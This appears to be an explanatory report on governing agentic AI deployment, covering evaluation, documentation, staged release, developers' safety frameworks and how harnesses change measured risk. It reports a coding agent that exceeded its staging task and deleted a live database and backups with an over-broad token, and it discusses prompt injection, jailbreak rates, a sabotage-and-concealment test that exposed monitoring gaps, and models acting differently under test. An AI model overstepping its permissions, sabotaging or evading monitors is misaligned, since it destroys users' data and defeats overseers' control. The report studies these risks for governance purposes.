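# Governing the Deployment of Agentic AI Systems: Evaluation, Documentation and Staged Release

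## Agentic systems, deployment decisions and what makes a decision checkable

An agentic AI system is an AI model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it carry out multi-step tasks with limited human input. Examples include a programming assistant that edits files and runs commands, and a browser assistant that fills in forms and buys tickets. Deployment means using such a system for real tasks. It can start inside the company that built the system (internal deployment) and extend to general release, when any paying customer or the public can use it.

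Developers govern deployment with three practices. Evaluation tests what the system can do and what it tends to do. Documentation records the tests, risks and safeguards in writing. Staged release extends access or permissions to larger groups in steps, with a check before each one. All three were developed for models that produced text or labels, where a person usually decided whether to act on the output. Agents often act without such a person, so deciding to deploy one also means deciding what it may do, where, and for whom.

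### What separates an agent from a chatbot

Researchers have no agreed definition of an AI agent. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) declined to choose one for *The AI Agent Index*, the first public database of deployed agentic systems. They worked with four loose properties: the system can reach a goal without exact instructions, its actions affect the world with little human involvement, it behaves as if it pursued an objective, and it plans over many steps. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) tightened these into entry conditions for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, and each of the 30 widely used products it covers had to meet all four.

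| Criterion | What the system must be able to do | Threshold in practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | Work with minimal oversight and make consequential decisions without continuous user input | At least level 2 of 5, where user and agent plan and carry out the work together |
| Goal complexity | Break a high-level objective into subgoals and plan over time | At least three tool calls (requests to run outside software) on its own, from a high-level task description |
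| Environmental interaction | Change its surroundings directly | Write access to a computer, and a choice of tools |
| Generality | Handle vague instructions and adapt to new, related tasks | No numerical threshold |

Environmental interaction matters most for deployment. An agent can hack a website itself, as Staufer and colleagues point out, while malicious code written by a chatbot does no harm until somebody runs it.

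The thresholds are low, and often only some modes of a product meet them. On the Index's scale, the user directs everything at level 1 and only observes at level 5. Ordinary chat is at level 1, while the "deep research" mode of the same product can range from level 3 to level 5. A user may not notice that one request gets an answer and the next sets off actions on live websites. An outsider therefore learns little from the fact that a company has released "an agent" without also knowing its settings.

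### One model, two harnesses

Most of those settings are in the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions and runs it step by step. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for agent safety, describes this process as a loop. The model outputs text and may request an action, but it has no direct access to files. The harness validates the request and executes it. The environment (files, databases, websites) changes and returns a result, which the harness formats for the next call to the model.

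Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent with write access to tidy up a project, and the model outputs a command that deletes a folder. The command does no harm if the harness runs it in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy that the programmer throws away afterwards, but the folder is lost if the harness runs it in the company's live code repository. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) makes the same point about network requests, which are harmless when the agent is fetching documentation and risky when they carry local data out. It concludes that permissions should depend on the details of the command, the state of the environment and the sensitivity of the data, as well as the tool's name.

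This went wrong in public in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the company's coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) deleted the live production database, which held customers' reservations, and its backups on 24 April in a single call to the cloud provider Railway. The agent's task was in a staging environment, a practice copy of the live system. Techzine reports that it hit a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it using an API token (a password for programs) meant for a limited function. The token carried broad permissions across Railway.

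Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained on Railway's blog that a delete command sent through the API took effect immediately, with no option to undo it, while the same command in the dashboard could be undone within 48 hours. Railway recovered the data and then extended the 48-hour window to the API. Tom's Hardware read the post as an admission of some culpability. The fix did not change the model, but if an identical agent made the same call now, PocketOS would have 48 hours to reverse the deletion.

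Two recent benchmarks suggest that this case was not unusual. *HarnessRisk* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness, and found that changing the harness could alter the same model's attack success rate (how often an attack on the agent works) more than fourfold. Unsafe behaviour often occurred in runs that completed the task, so a good score for usefulness is weak evidence of safety. *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026), which covers coding agents, found that weaker models caused harm under most harnesses, whereas stronger models could cause harm on a task under one harness but not under another. If that pattern holds, the harness will matter more as models improve. Neither benchmark shows which feature of a harness makes the difference, and *HarnessRisk* cautions that individual runs do not establish causes. Even so, a safety result applies to the configuration tested, and does not automatically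 carry over when someone puts the model into a different one.

### What a deployment decision contains

It follows that "should we release the model?" is too coarse a question. A deployment decision for an agentic system contains at least six choices:

1. Which model version. Test results and known faults attach to a particular version, and an update can make them obsolete.
2. Which tools: a file editor, a full command line, a browser, a payment service.
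3. Which permissions. A tool that can delete a database is a different tool when its token covers only the practice copy.
4. Which users, from a handful of employees to anyone with a credit card.
5. Which safeguards, meaning measures that lower risk, such as monitoring, refusal training or human approval. Some command-line agents in the 2025 Index ask for confirmation before they edit files or run commands; some browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logins and payments.
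6. What would reverse the decision: which evidence would lead to withdrawal, who could order it, and how much of the agent's work anyone could still undo. Four of the 30 agents in the Index run autonomously with no documented way to stop them.

Often no single company makes all six decisions. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic supplied the model, Cursor the harness, PocketOS the workspace where the token was stored, and Railway the rule about what a delete command did. Each choice looks defensible on its own. Railway's interface, for example, behaved as people writing automated deployment scripts had always expected. Staufer and colleagues describe the same fragmentation across the industry, where the company that builds an agent platform cannot foresee every use and the business that deploys the agent cannot look inside the model.

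### Where the three practices come from

The case for testing and documenting models before release grew out of failures that were found only after release. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes how Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, discovered that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and went on to measure their errors on darker-skinned women. If such models came with any documentation, it would not have warned a buyer about these failures.

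"Model Cards for Model Reporting", presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that a released model be accompanied by a model card, a record of one or two pages. The card names the model's version, intended uses and out-of-scope uses. It breaks test results down by group and condition, so that readers can see when a model with a good average performs badly for some people. It also has a field for decision thresholds. The two worked examples were a detector of smiles in photographs and a detector of toxic comments, both of which could only return a score.

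The best-known trial of staged release came in 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) in February, then 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI's own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), says the purpose was to allow time between releases to analyse risks and benefits. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) lists the uses of that time as testing for bias, preparing for misuse and letting society adapt. MIT Technology Review reported in 2019 that some researchers thought the approach a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. It added that OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" only in May, after the first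 version was out.

Staged release has changed since then. OpenAI released its model in stages by size, and it could not undo any step, because nobody can recall model weights (the files of parameters) once others have copied them. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can instead add users, tools and permissions in stages, and can withdraw them later. It keeps that control only while the weights stay private. The image generator Stable Diffusion began as a hosted service in 2022, and its weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

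System cards came after model cards. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising them, on the argument that a card about the model alone leaves too much out, because risk also arises from the data and the product. The name now covers different kinds of document. Meta's 22 cards mostly explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's report safety tests of frontier models. Only four agents in the 2025 Index had a system card for the agent itself. Companies have also published safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which call for stronger safeguards at higher levels of dangerous ability.

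### Four conditions for a checkable decision

A decision is checkable if someone outside the developer can tell whether it was sound. The working test has four conditions and is meant for comparing cases. It does not come from any standard or law.

1. The developer wrote the criterion before it saw the result.
2. Outsiders can inspect the evidence.
3. The decision visibly follows from the criterion and the evidence, or the developer explains the departure.
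4. Later events could show that the decision was wrong.

The conditions concern only whether anyone other than the developer could find out if a decision was good. A decision can meet them and still be bad, and a developer that writes nothing down may happen to make a good one.

GPT-2 is a useful first case because OpenAI was unusually open about it and still met the conditions only in part. OpenAI did best on the evidence. In its November 2019 post on the final release, it published a Cornell survey in which people rated the credibility of the model's text at 6.91 out of 10 for the full version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. Outside partners did much of the research, and anyone could download the model and test it.

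The first problem is the criterion for release. OpenAI wrote that the small gain in credibility made it more inclined to release the model, but its August post had given no figure for how large a gain would have counted against release. The same post said that a deployed detector of machine-written text would probably need an accuracy of 99.9 percent or more. By November, OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output. The company judged this too low for the detector to be used on its own, but released the model anyway. This broke no promise, since OpenAI had never made detection a condition of release. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI counted the 95 percent figure against release but found other reasons stronger, or did not count it at all.

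The third condition has the same gap. In August, OpenAI said that its partners' findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, might change its plan. One partner, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism, then showed that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI reported this in its November post but did not specify what sort of finding would have stopped the release.

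On the fourth, OpenAI wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Later events could in principle contradict that, though OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of all threats. Railway's statement that every deletion now waits 48 hours is much easier to disprove, because a single customer could do so with a test database.

Inspection also has to work when the inspector depends on the developer for access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering report.

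### Why none of the practices works alone

Suppose a company wants to let a coding agent work in its live repository. It tests the agent on 200 tasks in a copy of the repository, and in three of them the agent changes files outside its assigned folder. If the company hasn't decided in advance how many such failures it will accept, one manager will call 1.5 percent excellent, another will call it alarming, and people who want to launch will favor the first view. If the company had written down beforehand that it would accept at most one such change in 200 tasks, the same result would have blocked the launch or forced someone to explain in writing why it did not.

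Suppose the company did have that rule, but its published record says only that the agent "met internal safety criteria". A reader cannot tell whether the copy held the same tokens as the live system, whether a person approved each command during the test, or which model version ran. These omissions matter, given the fourfold differences that *HarnessRisk* measured. Without those details, readers have to rely on trust in the developer, which the document was supposed to make less necessary.

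The company then gives the agent to ten engineers for two weeks before releasing it to everyone else. If the plan sets no conditions for extending or ending the trial, the agent reaches everyone on day fifteen whatever happens, and the trial only delays the release. A delay is useful if people use the time, as OpenAI's partners did in 2019, but it can become less useful as others replicate the model. By August of that year, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The same two weeks become a test if the company sets a rule for leaving the stage. For example, the agent might have to complete 1,000 tasks without changing anything outside the assigned folder, and go back to the sandbox after the first such change. The company would also need logs good enough to count these changes and someone with the authority to pull the agent back.

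## Setting the release criteria before testing

A limit such as one stray change in 200 tasks sets the meaning of a test result before anyone has seen it. The companies that build the most capable models try to do the same for much larger dangers in their safety frameworks, which have four parts. The developer names a category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, and sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it has to act. It also states which safeguards a system needs above that level and who decides whether they are good enough. If any of these parts is missing, a company may agree that its model has passed the threshold and still have no rule for what to do next.

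### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes five steps from test to decision.

1. OpenAI decides which dangers to track. A danger qualifies if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Three areas qualify: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.
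2. Testers compare the model with two levels. At High, it could amplify existing routes to severe harm. At Critical, it could open routes that have no precedent. The finding goes into a Capabilities Report.
3. The level determines the duty. A High system needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before anyone deploys it. A Critical system needs them during development as well, when there may be no product to release.
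4. A Safeguards Report explains how OpenAI designed the protections and checked that they work. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, reads both reports, judges the residual risk and recommends approval, further tests or stronger protection.
5. OpenAI's leadership takes the final decision, and undertakes to look again if new evidence emerges.

OpenAI defined the levels in advance, but not how much remaining risk is too much. It set no figure for "sufficiently minimize", and the people who judge whether a model meets that standard all work for OpenAI. Outsiders can therefore learn that a model is rated High and that these people found its safeguards sufficient, but not what they would have found insufficient.

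The requirement that a danger be measurable matters a good deal for agents, because some of the most worrying things they could do have no High or Critical threshold. OpenAI instead lists long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, self-replication and the undermining of safeguards as Research Categories, for which it is still developing threat models and tests.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Because of the duty to protect a model during development, many Astra and cyber-related research workloads then stayed paused until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting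 the framework, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of 8 July 2026, has the same parts but connects them more loosely. Since version 3.0 of 24 February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, with a set of measures for each at every threshold. Under the industry-wide set, developers should give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely, but Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following that set unilaterally.

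| Threshold | What AI systems could do at this point | Anthropic's own plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Keep or improve its current "ASL-3" protections, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests and controls against theft of the model |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detection |
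| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe | Publish the systems' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the level of risk |
| Automated research in key domains | Fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams | Log and analyse all critical AI development, fund security research, and submit risk reports to outside review |

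Anthropic bases the decision on a risk report, which it publishes every three to six months rather than with each model. Its experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to deploy. Afterwards, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Both bodies must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that rivals' models pose the same risks anyway.

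Anthropic has amended the text four times since February. Version 3.1 clarified the threshold for automated research and the company's freedom to pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2 let the Trust demand an outside review and approve the reviewers, and version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for novel weapons. In version 3.4, Anthropic changed the research threshold again and made it policy to disclose every redaction in a public risk report. It also guaranteed access to the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance.

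Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was more tentative at its launch in early 2024 than OpenAI's rule, which requires a High system to have sufficient safeguards before anyone deploys it. According to Karnofsky (2024) in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Google DeepMind listed capabilities it intended to test for and stronger mitigations it might then require, and presented the whole document as exploratory.

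### Choices in writing a criterion

Anyone writing a release criterion for an agent has to decide whether it concerns what the system can do or what it tends to do. Capability is the safer basis when the worry is misuse. A malicious user will push the system to its limits, so its behaviour under normal conditions proves little, but an agent that cannot design a pathogen when experts push it to will not do so for an amateur. For accidents like the PocketOS agent's deletion of a database, the criterion has to concern behaviour, because any coding agent good enough to be useful could have sent that command. A capability threshold low enough to catch it would rule out the whole product.

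Behaviour is harder to test, because a model may act differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic cites this as a reason it can offer no guarantees about misaligned systems. Its threshold for such systems combines how much people rely on the system, what it can access, and how capable it is of acting covertly. Of these, the company deploying an agent directly controls access, so a criterion that covers permissions can bind a company that knows nothing about the model's internals.

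A criterion can also be absolute or relative to rival models. An absolute criterion requires a system to be safe enough regardless of what other developers sell, so a reader can apply it without studying the competition. The argument for a relative criterion is that the public faces the combined risk from all developers. If a careful company holds back a model while a careless one ships its equivalent, the danger remains and the careful company loses influence. But if every developer measures itself against the others, one lax release can lower the standard for all of them. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to say when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the existing risk from rivals' models.

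Developers also have to choose between fixed numbers and expert judgement. Anthropic's early policy relied more on numbers. It required tests every three months and a sixfold safety buffer, so that tests would give warning well before a model reached a threshold. In its policy change log, Anthropic (2026) admits that one round of tests finished three days late and that some tests were not designed to establish the buffer. These lapses are small but unambiguous, and the company could find and report them because the rules contained numbers.

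Anthropic moved away from such rules in October 2024. It argued that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or set off false alarms, and that the science could not support a precise buffer. It extended the interval to six months and asked its experts to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The drawback of that approach was visible by February 2026, when Anthropic reported that ruling out one of its research thresholds for Claude Opus 4.6 required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

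A release criterion can specify a clear number that is still wrong. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic now bars any new model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, with an exception for safety work, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. An employee could check compliance with either rule by counting days, but deciding how many days people need to understand a new model takes judgement. It is sensible to use that judgement to choose the number before testing, then keep to it during the test.

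### A vague criterion made testable

Suppose a company builds an agent that reads suppliers' invoices and pays them. The launch plan says that the agent must "reliably avoid unauthorised payments" before wider release. No result could clearly fail this. "Reliably" has no number, and one manager may take "unauthorised" to mean fraud while another includes paying the same bill twice. A testable version might read:

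The agent moves from the trial group to the whole finance department only if it makes no unauthorised payment on 3,000 invoices. The audit team draws these at random from the past year and runs them in a copy of the payment system, with the model, tools and permissions planned for release. A payment is unauthorised if the payee, bank account or amount differs from the approved purchase order, or if the company has already paid the invoice. The head of financial control, who does not report to the product team, decides whether the agent moves, and must file a written reason before any move that departs from the limit. The results of every run count, and any change to the model, tools or permissions requires a new run.

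The sample size depends on the error rate the company wants to rule out, here one in 1,000. If the agent's true error rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of a clean run on *n* invoices is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one in 1,000 and *n* at 3,000, that chance is about 5 percent, so a clean run lets the company reject an error rate of one in 1,000 or higher with 95 percent confidence. After a clean run on only 200 invoices, the company could not rule out an error rate of almost 1.5 percent at the same confidence level.

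A limit of zero also blocks some good agents. One that errs once in 10,000 invoices, ten times better than the company needs, still has a 26 percent chance of making at least one error in the test. The company could instead allow one error in a test of about 4,750 invoices. This requires a longer test, but it gives the same protection against a bad agent and cuts the good agent's chance of failing to about 8 percent. Either rule is defensible if the company picks it beforehand, but switching to the larger sample after one error on the smaller one is not, and neither is repeating the test until the agent passes. With twenty fresh samples, an agent that errs once in 1,000 invoices has a 64 percent chance of passing at least once.

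The calculation covers only invoices like last year's. A random sample will contain few forgeries, but a fraudster who learns how the agent reads a document can send it hundreds. The company needs a separate test set of forged invoices with its own limit, and it should not average the two results.

### One threshold, two readings

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research leaves open several details that the invoice rule settles. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if there is "dramatic acceleration", which means that Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

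Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, so "effective" scale grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity is a much smaller change, because experiments also need computing power, which doesn't grow when people work faster. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation nonprofit METR, estimates, with great uncertainty, that doubling progress might require researchers to work ten times as fast.

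The wording of the threshold has changed several times. Anthropic originally set it at fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or at dramatic acceleration in "the rate of effective scaling". It split these into separate levels in March 2025. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean researchers' productivity, and version 3.1 excluded that interpretation. In July 2026 Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. In the same entry, it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

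In September 2026 Anthropic had found no sustained doubling attributable to AI. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to the newsletter writer thezvi. On 5 November METR published a study of Anthropic's research, based on access to internal data. It estimated the pace at about twice the earlier rate, with 1.3 or 3 times also possible. A day later Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared the study with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted study. METR, her employer, took a more guarded official position. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July low and called it plausible that they had crossed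 Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report on where the company stood against its policy. The prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale already warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that the finding rested on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A system card dated 9 November had said that the newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

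Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. That is a fair defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it exposes two gaps in the criterion. The wording "observe or expect" allows a forecast to satisfy it, and there is no rule for judging an estimate that runs from 1.3 to 3. The same data would meet the criterion for a reader who goes by the central estimate but not for one who wants proof of a doubling. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot settle the matter from the evidence either.

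The policy also leaves unclear when its strictest duties begin. They apply to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. If a risk report covers such a model and contains significant redactions, an outside reviewer must examine the full version. But dramatic acceleration describes the pace of a company's progress, not a property of any single model. Anthropic could therefore determine that it had met the threshold while maintaining that its newest released model had not.

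### How criteria loosen

People can argue over what an ambiguous rule means, but a developer can also change the rule itself. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next level of capability. The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds, or if it had passed one and Anthropic had the stronger safeguards running.

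Version 3.0 dropped the promise. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving a highly capable model. In the first, Anthropic has a significant lead and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In the second, every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic falls short of their standard. Neither covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which may well be the usual case. Amodei wrote in a November 2026 essay, as Freedom Bunker reported, that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In a close race, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. It does sometimes pause, and Amodei announced in the same essay a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, but no outsider could have said beforehand that the policy required it.

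Anthropic's reason is the collective action problem. If one developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen when it made the change. Its reasoning is also in tension with another of its arguments. In a reply that thezvi reprinted in October 2026, Amodei defended a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier raises the standard for all by showing that responsible development is possible. If rivals do respond to examples, a promise to pause could influence them too. It is unclear whether they would copy a promise that put them at a disadvantage, and so far nobody has evidence from an actual unilateral pause.

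OpenAI allows itself similar flexibility in a different way. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment, and assess that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's. Outsiders could see the announcement, but for the rest they would rely on an assessment that OpenAI made just after a competitor had released its system.

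Removing a category also loosens a framework. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set a Critical threshold for content able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own natural interest. The 2025 update moved persuasion out of the framework and placed it under other company rules because, OpenAI said, it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found this explanation unconvincing, since the developer still has a part in addressing manipulation even though many remedies may lie with society at large. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* has a risk tier for the related danger of harmful manipulation, and one for loss of control.

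OpenAI describes that document, which is of a newer kind, as applying parts of the company's approach to specific regulatory obligations. Anthropic likewise addresses SB 53, California's frontier AI law, in a separate compliance framework, saying it wants to keep its main policy focused on the gravest risks. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objected that the compliance framework is weaker than the main policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. According to thezvi's summary, Amodei defended both the compliance framework and version 3.0 as necessary for flexibility. A reader who finds a reassuring rule in one of a company's two frameworks therefore has to check whether the other also contains it, and which framework the company is legally accountable for.

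Karnofsky gave the best general defence of these revisions in December 2024, before most of them were made. He argued that risk management in fields such as nuclear power matured over decades, which AI developers do not have. They release products early and improve them in use, and he proposed that they treat safety commitments the same way, by publishing something vague and under-justified, noticing what goes wrong, and fixing it. On this view, critics should focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list and eventually resolve the open questions.

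Anthropic does well by the first of those measures, with nine versions in under three years and a public log of changes. It does less well by the second, because its research threshold has been an acknowledged problem through several rewrites, and the July wording did not prevent the dispute in November. The changes to that threshold still fit Karnofsky's model, because each addressed a confusion that readers or staff had found. The pause pledge fits the model less well, because iteration depends on feedback from use. Anthropic withdrew the pledge two weeks after reporting how hard it had become to rule out that a model had crossed a research threshold, and before any unilateral pause had shown whether rivals would follow or race ahead.

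## Testing the agent with its tools and permissions

The invoice rule required the company to test the agent with the model, tools and permissions it planned to release. Testers of frontier models often deliberately use a setup that differs from the planned product. They switch off safeguards, supply a special harness or build a situation designed to elicit misbehavior, because ordinary use would take too long to reveal what they want to know. To interpret a test result, a reader needs to know what the testers set out to measure and how they ran the system.

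### Ability, tendency and protection

A capability evaluation measures what a system can do when testers try to draw out its best performance. A behavioural evaluation measures what it tends to do without that pressure. A safeguard test measures whether the protections hold against a user, a hostile document or the model itself.

| Kind of test | Applied to the invoice agent | What it leaves open |
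| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability evaluation | With safeguards off, can it get into bank accounts it has no right to use? | Whether it would ever try, and whether anything would stop it |
| Behavioural evaluation | Given an ordinary month of invoices, does it pay only what the purchase orders allow? | What a fraudster could make it do |
| Safeguard test | Do the payment limits and fraud checks hold against forged invoices? | How much damage the agent could do once a check fails |

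OpenAI reported on capability, alignment and resistance to jailbreaking separately when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) rated the model's cybersecurity capability Critical. It also called Astra better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and harder to jailbreak, meaning that users have more trouble getting round its refusals. These findings are compatible because Astra could do more damage than Sol if someone got past its protections, yet still be less likely to cause trouble in ordinary use.

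Testers switch safeguards off in capability evaluations because a refusal would hide whether the model could have done the task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did so for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), in which models tried to take control of a fictional company's research network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, while another model, Sol, failed every time. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. AISI cautions that the results do not show how the models perform with safeguards on, as they are in the public product.

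Failure in a capability evaluation is harder to interpret than success. The security company Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI used different targets, so both findings can be right, but AISI's December findings gave reason to doubt that Irregular had found a general limit on Astra. Time limits also affect results. GPT-6 Astra's median solution in the AISI test took 42.6 hours, so a 40-hour cut-off would have turned at least half of its successes into failures. AISI has found more generally that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability.

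The results of safeguard tests depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two measurements of resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document for the agent to read. In OpenAI's own automated test, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of the time. The security company Gray Swan, using 1,810 selected attacks, estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5 percent of the time against Astra and 27.0 percent against Sol. If each attempt had the same independent chance of working, Astra's 8.5 percent would mean about 0.6 percent per attempt, which is much closer to the 0.21 percent in OpenAI's test. The rate over repeated attempts still matters in deployment, because a fraudster may be able to send the invoice agent a new forgery every day.

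OpenAI also tested its monitoring by instructing Astra to sabotage a reconstruction of the company's systems and hide what it was doing. A monitor that could see both the model's reasoning and its actions, and was tuned to catch as much as possible, missed almost nothing. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice did less well, and sometimes did not give the sabotage a high enough priority to page the security team. OpenAI could not have found this weakness by measuring how often Astra misbehaves unprompted.

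### One model, two scores

*HarnessRisk* found that the same model can be much easier to attack in one harness than in another. Capability scores can vary just as much between harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the agent must work out the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores for Astra from its release day, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

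The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. The runs' different reasoning effort settings do not explain the gap. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8 percent in the Standard harness and 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter, where it reached 96.7 percent even with reasoning effort set to "none".

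ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison between companies' models, and the Provider Adapter as a measure of what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other can mislead. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9 percent in the adapter against Sol's 7.8 percent in the Standard harness. Some of that difference predated Astra. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had attributed a threefold improvement to retained reasoning and condensed conversations.

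The right harness for testing an agent before release depends on the risk being assessed. To test whether the agent crosses a capability threshold for misuse, evaluators need the strongest harness a determined user could build, since customers who buy access to the bare model can supply their own. To test whether it meets a behavioural criterion, they need the harness that customers will get, with the same instructions and permissions.

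Instructions alone can change how models compare. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces with ambiguous tasks and complicated permissions, first without and then with a policy on when to ask for the user's approval. Without the policy, Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0 percent of the relevant tests and Astra in 6.8 percent. With the policy, which is the default for users, the rates were 7.4 and 4.3 percent, so the gap between the models shrank from 31 percentage points to 3. A customer deciding whether to replace Sol needs the rates with the policy, unless they plan to remove the approval step, in which case they need the rates without it.

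### Scoring a model that cheats

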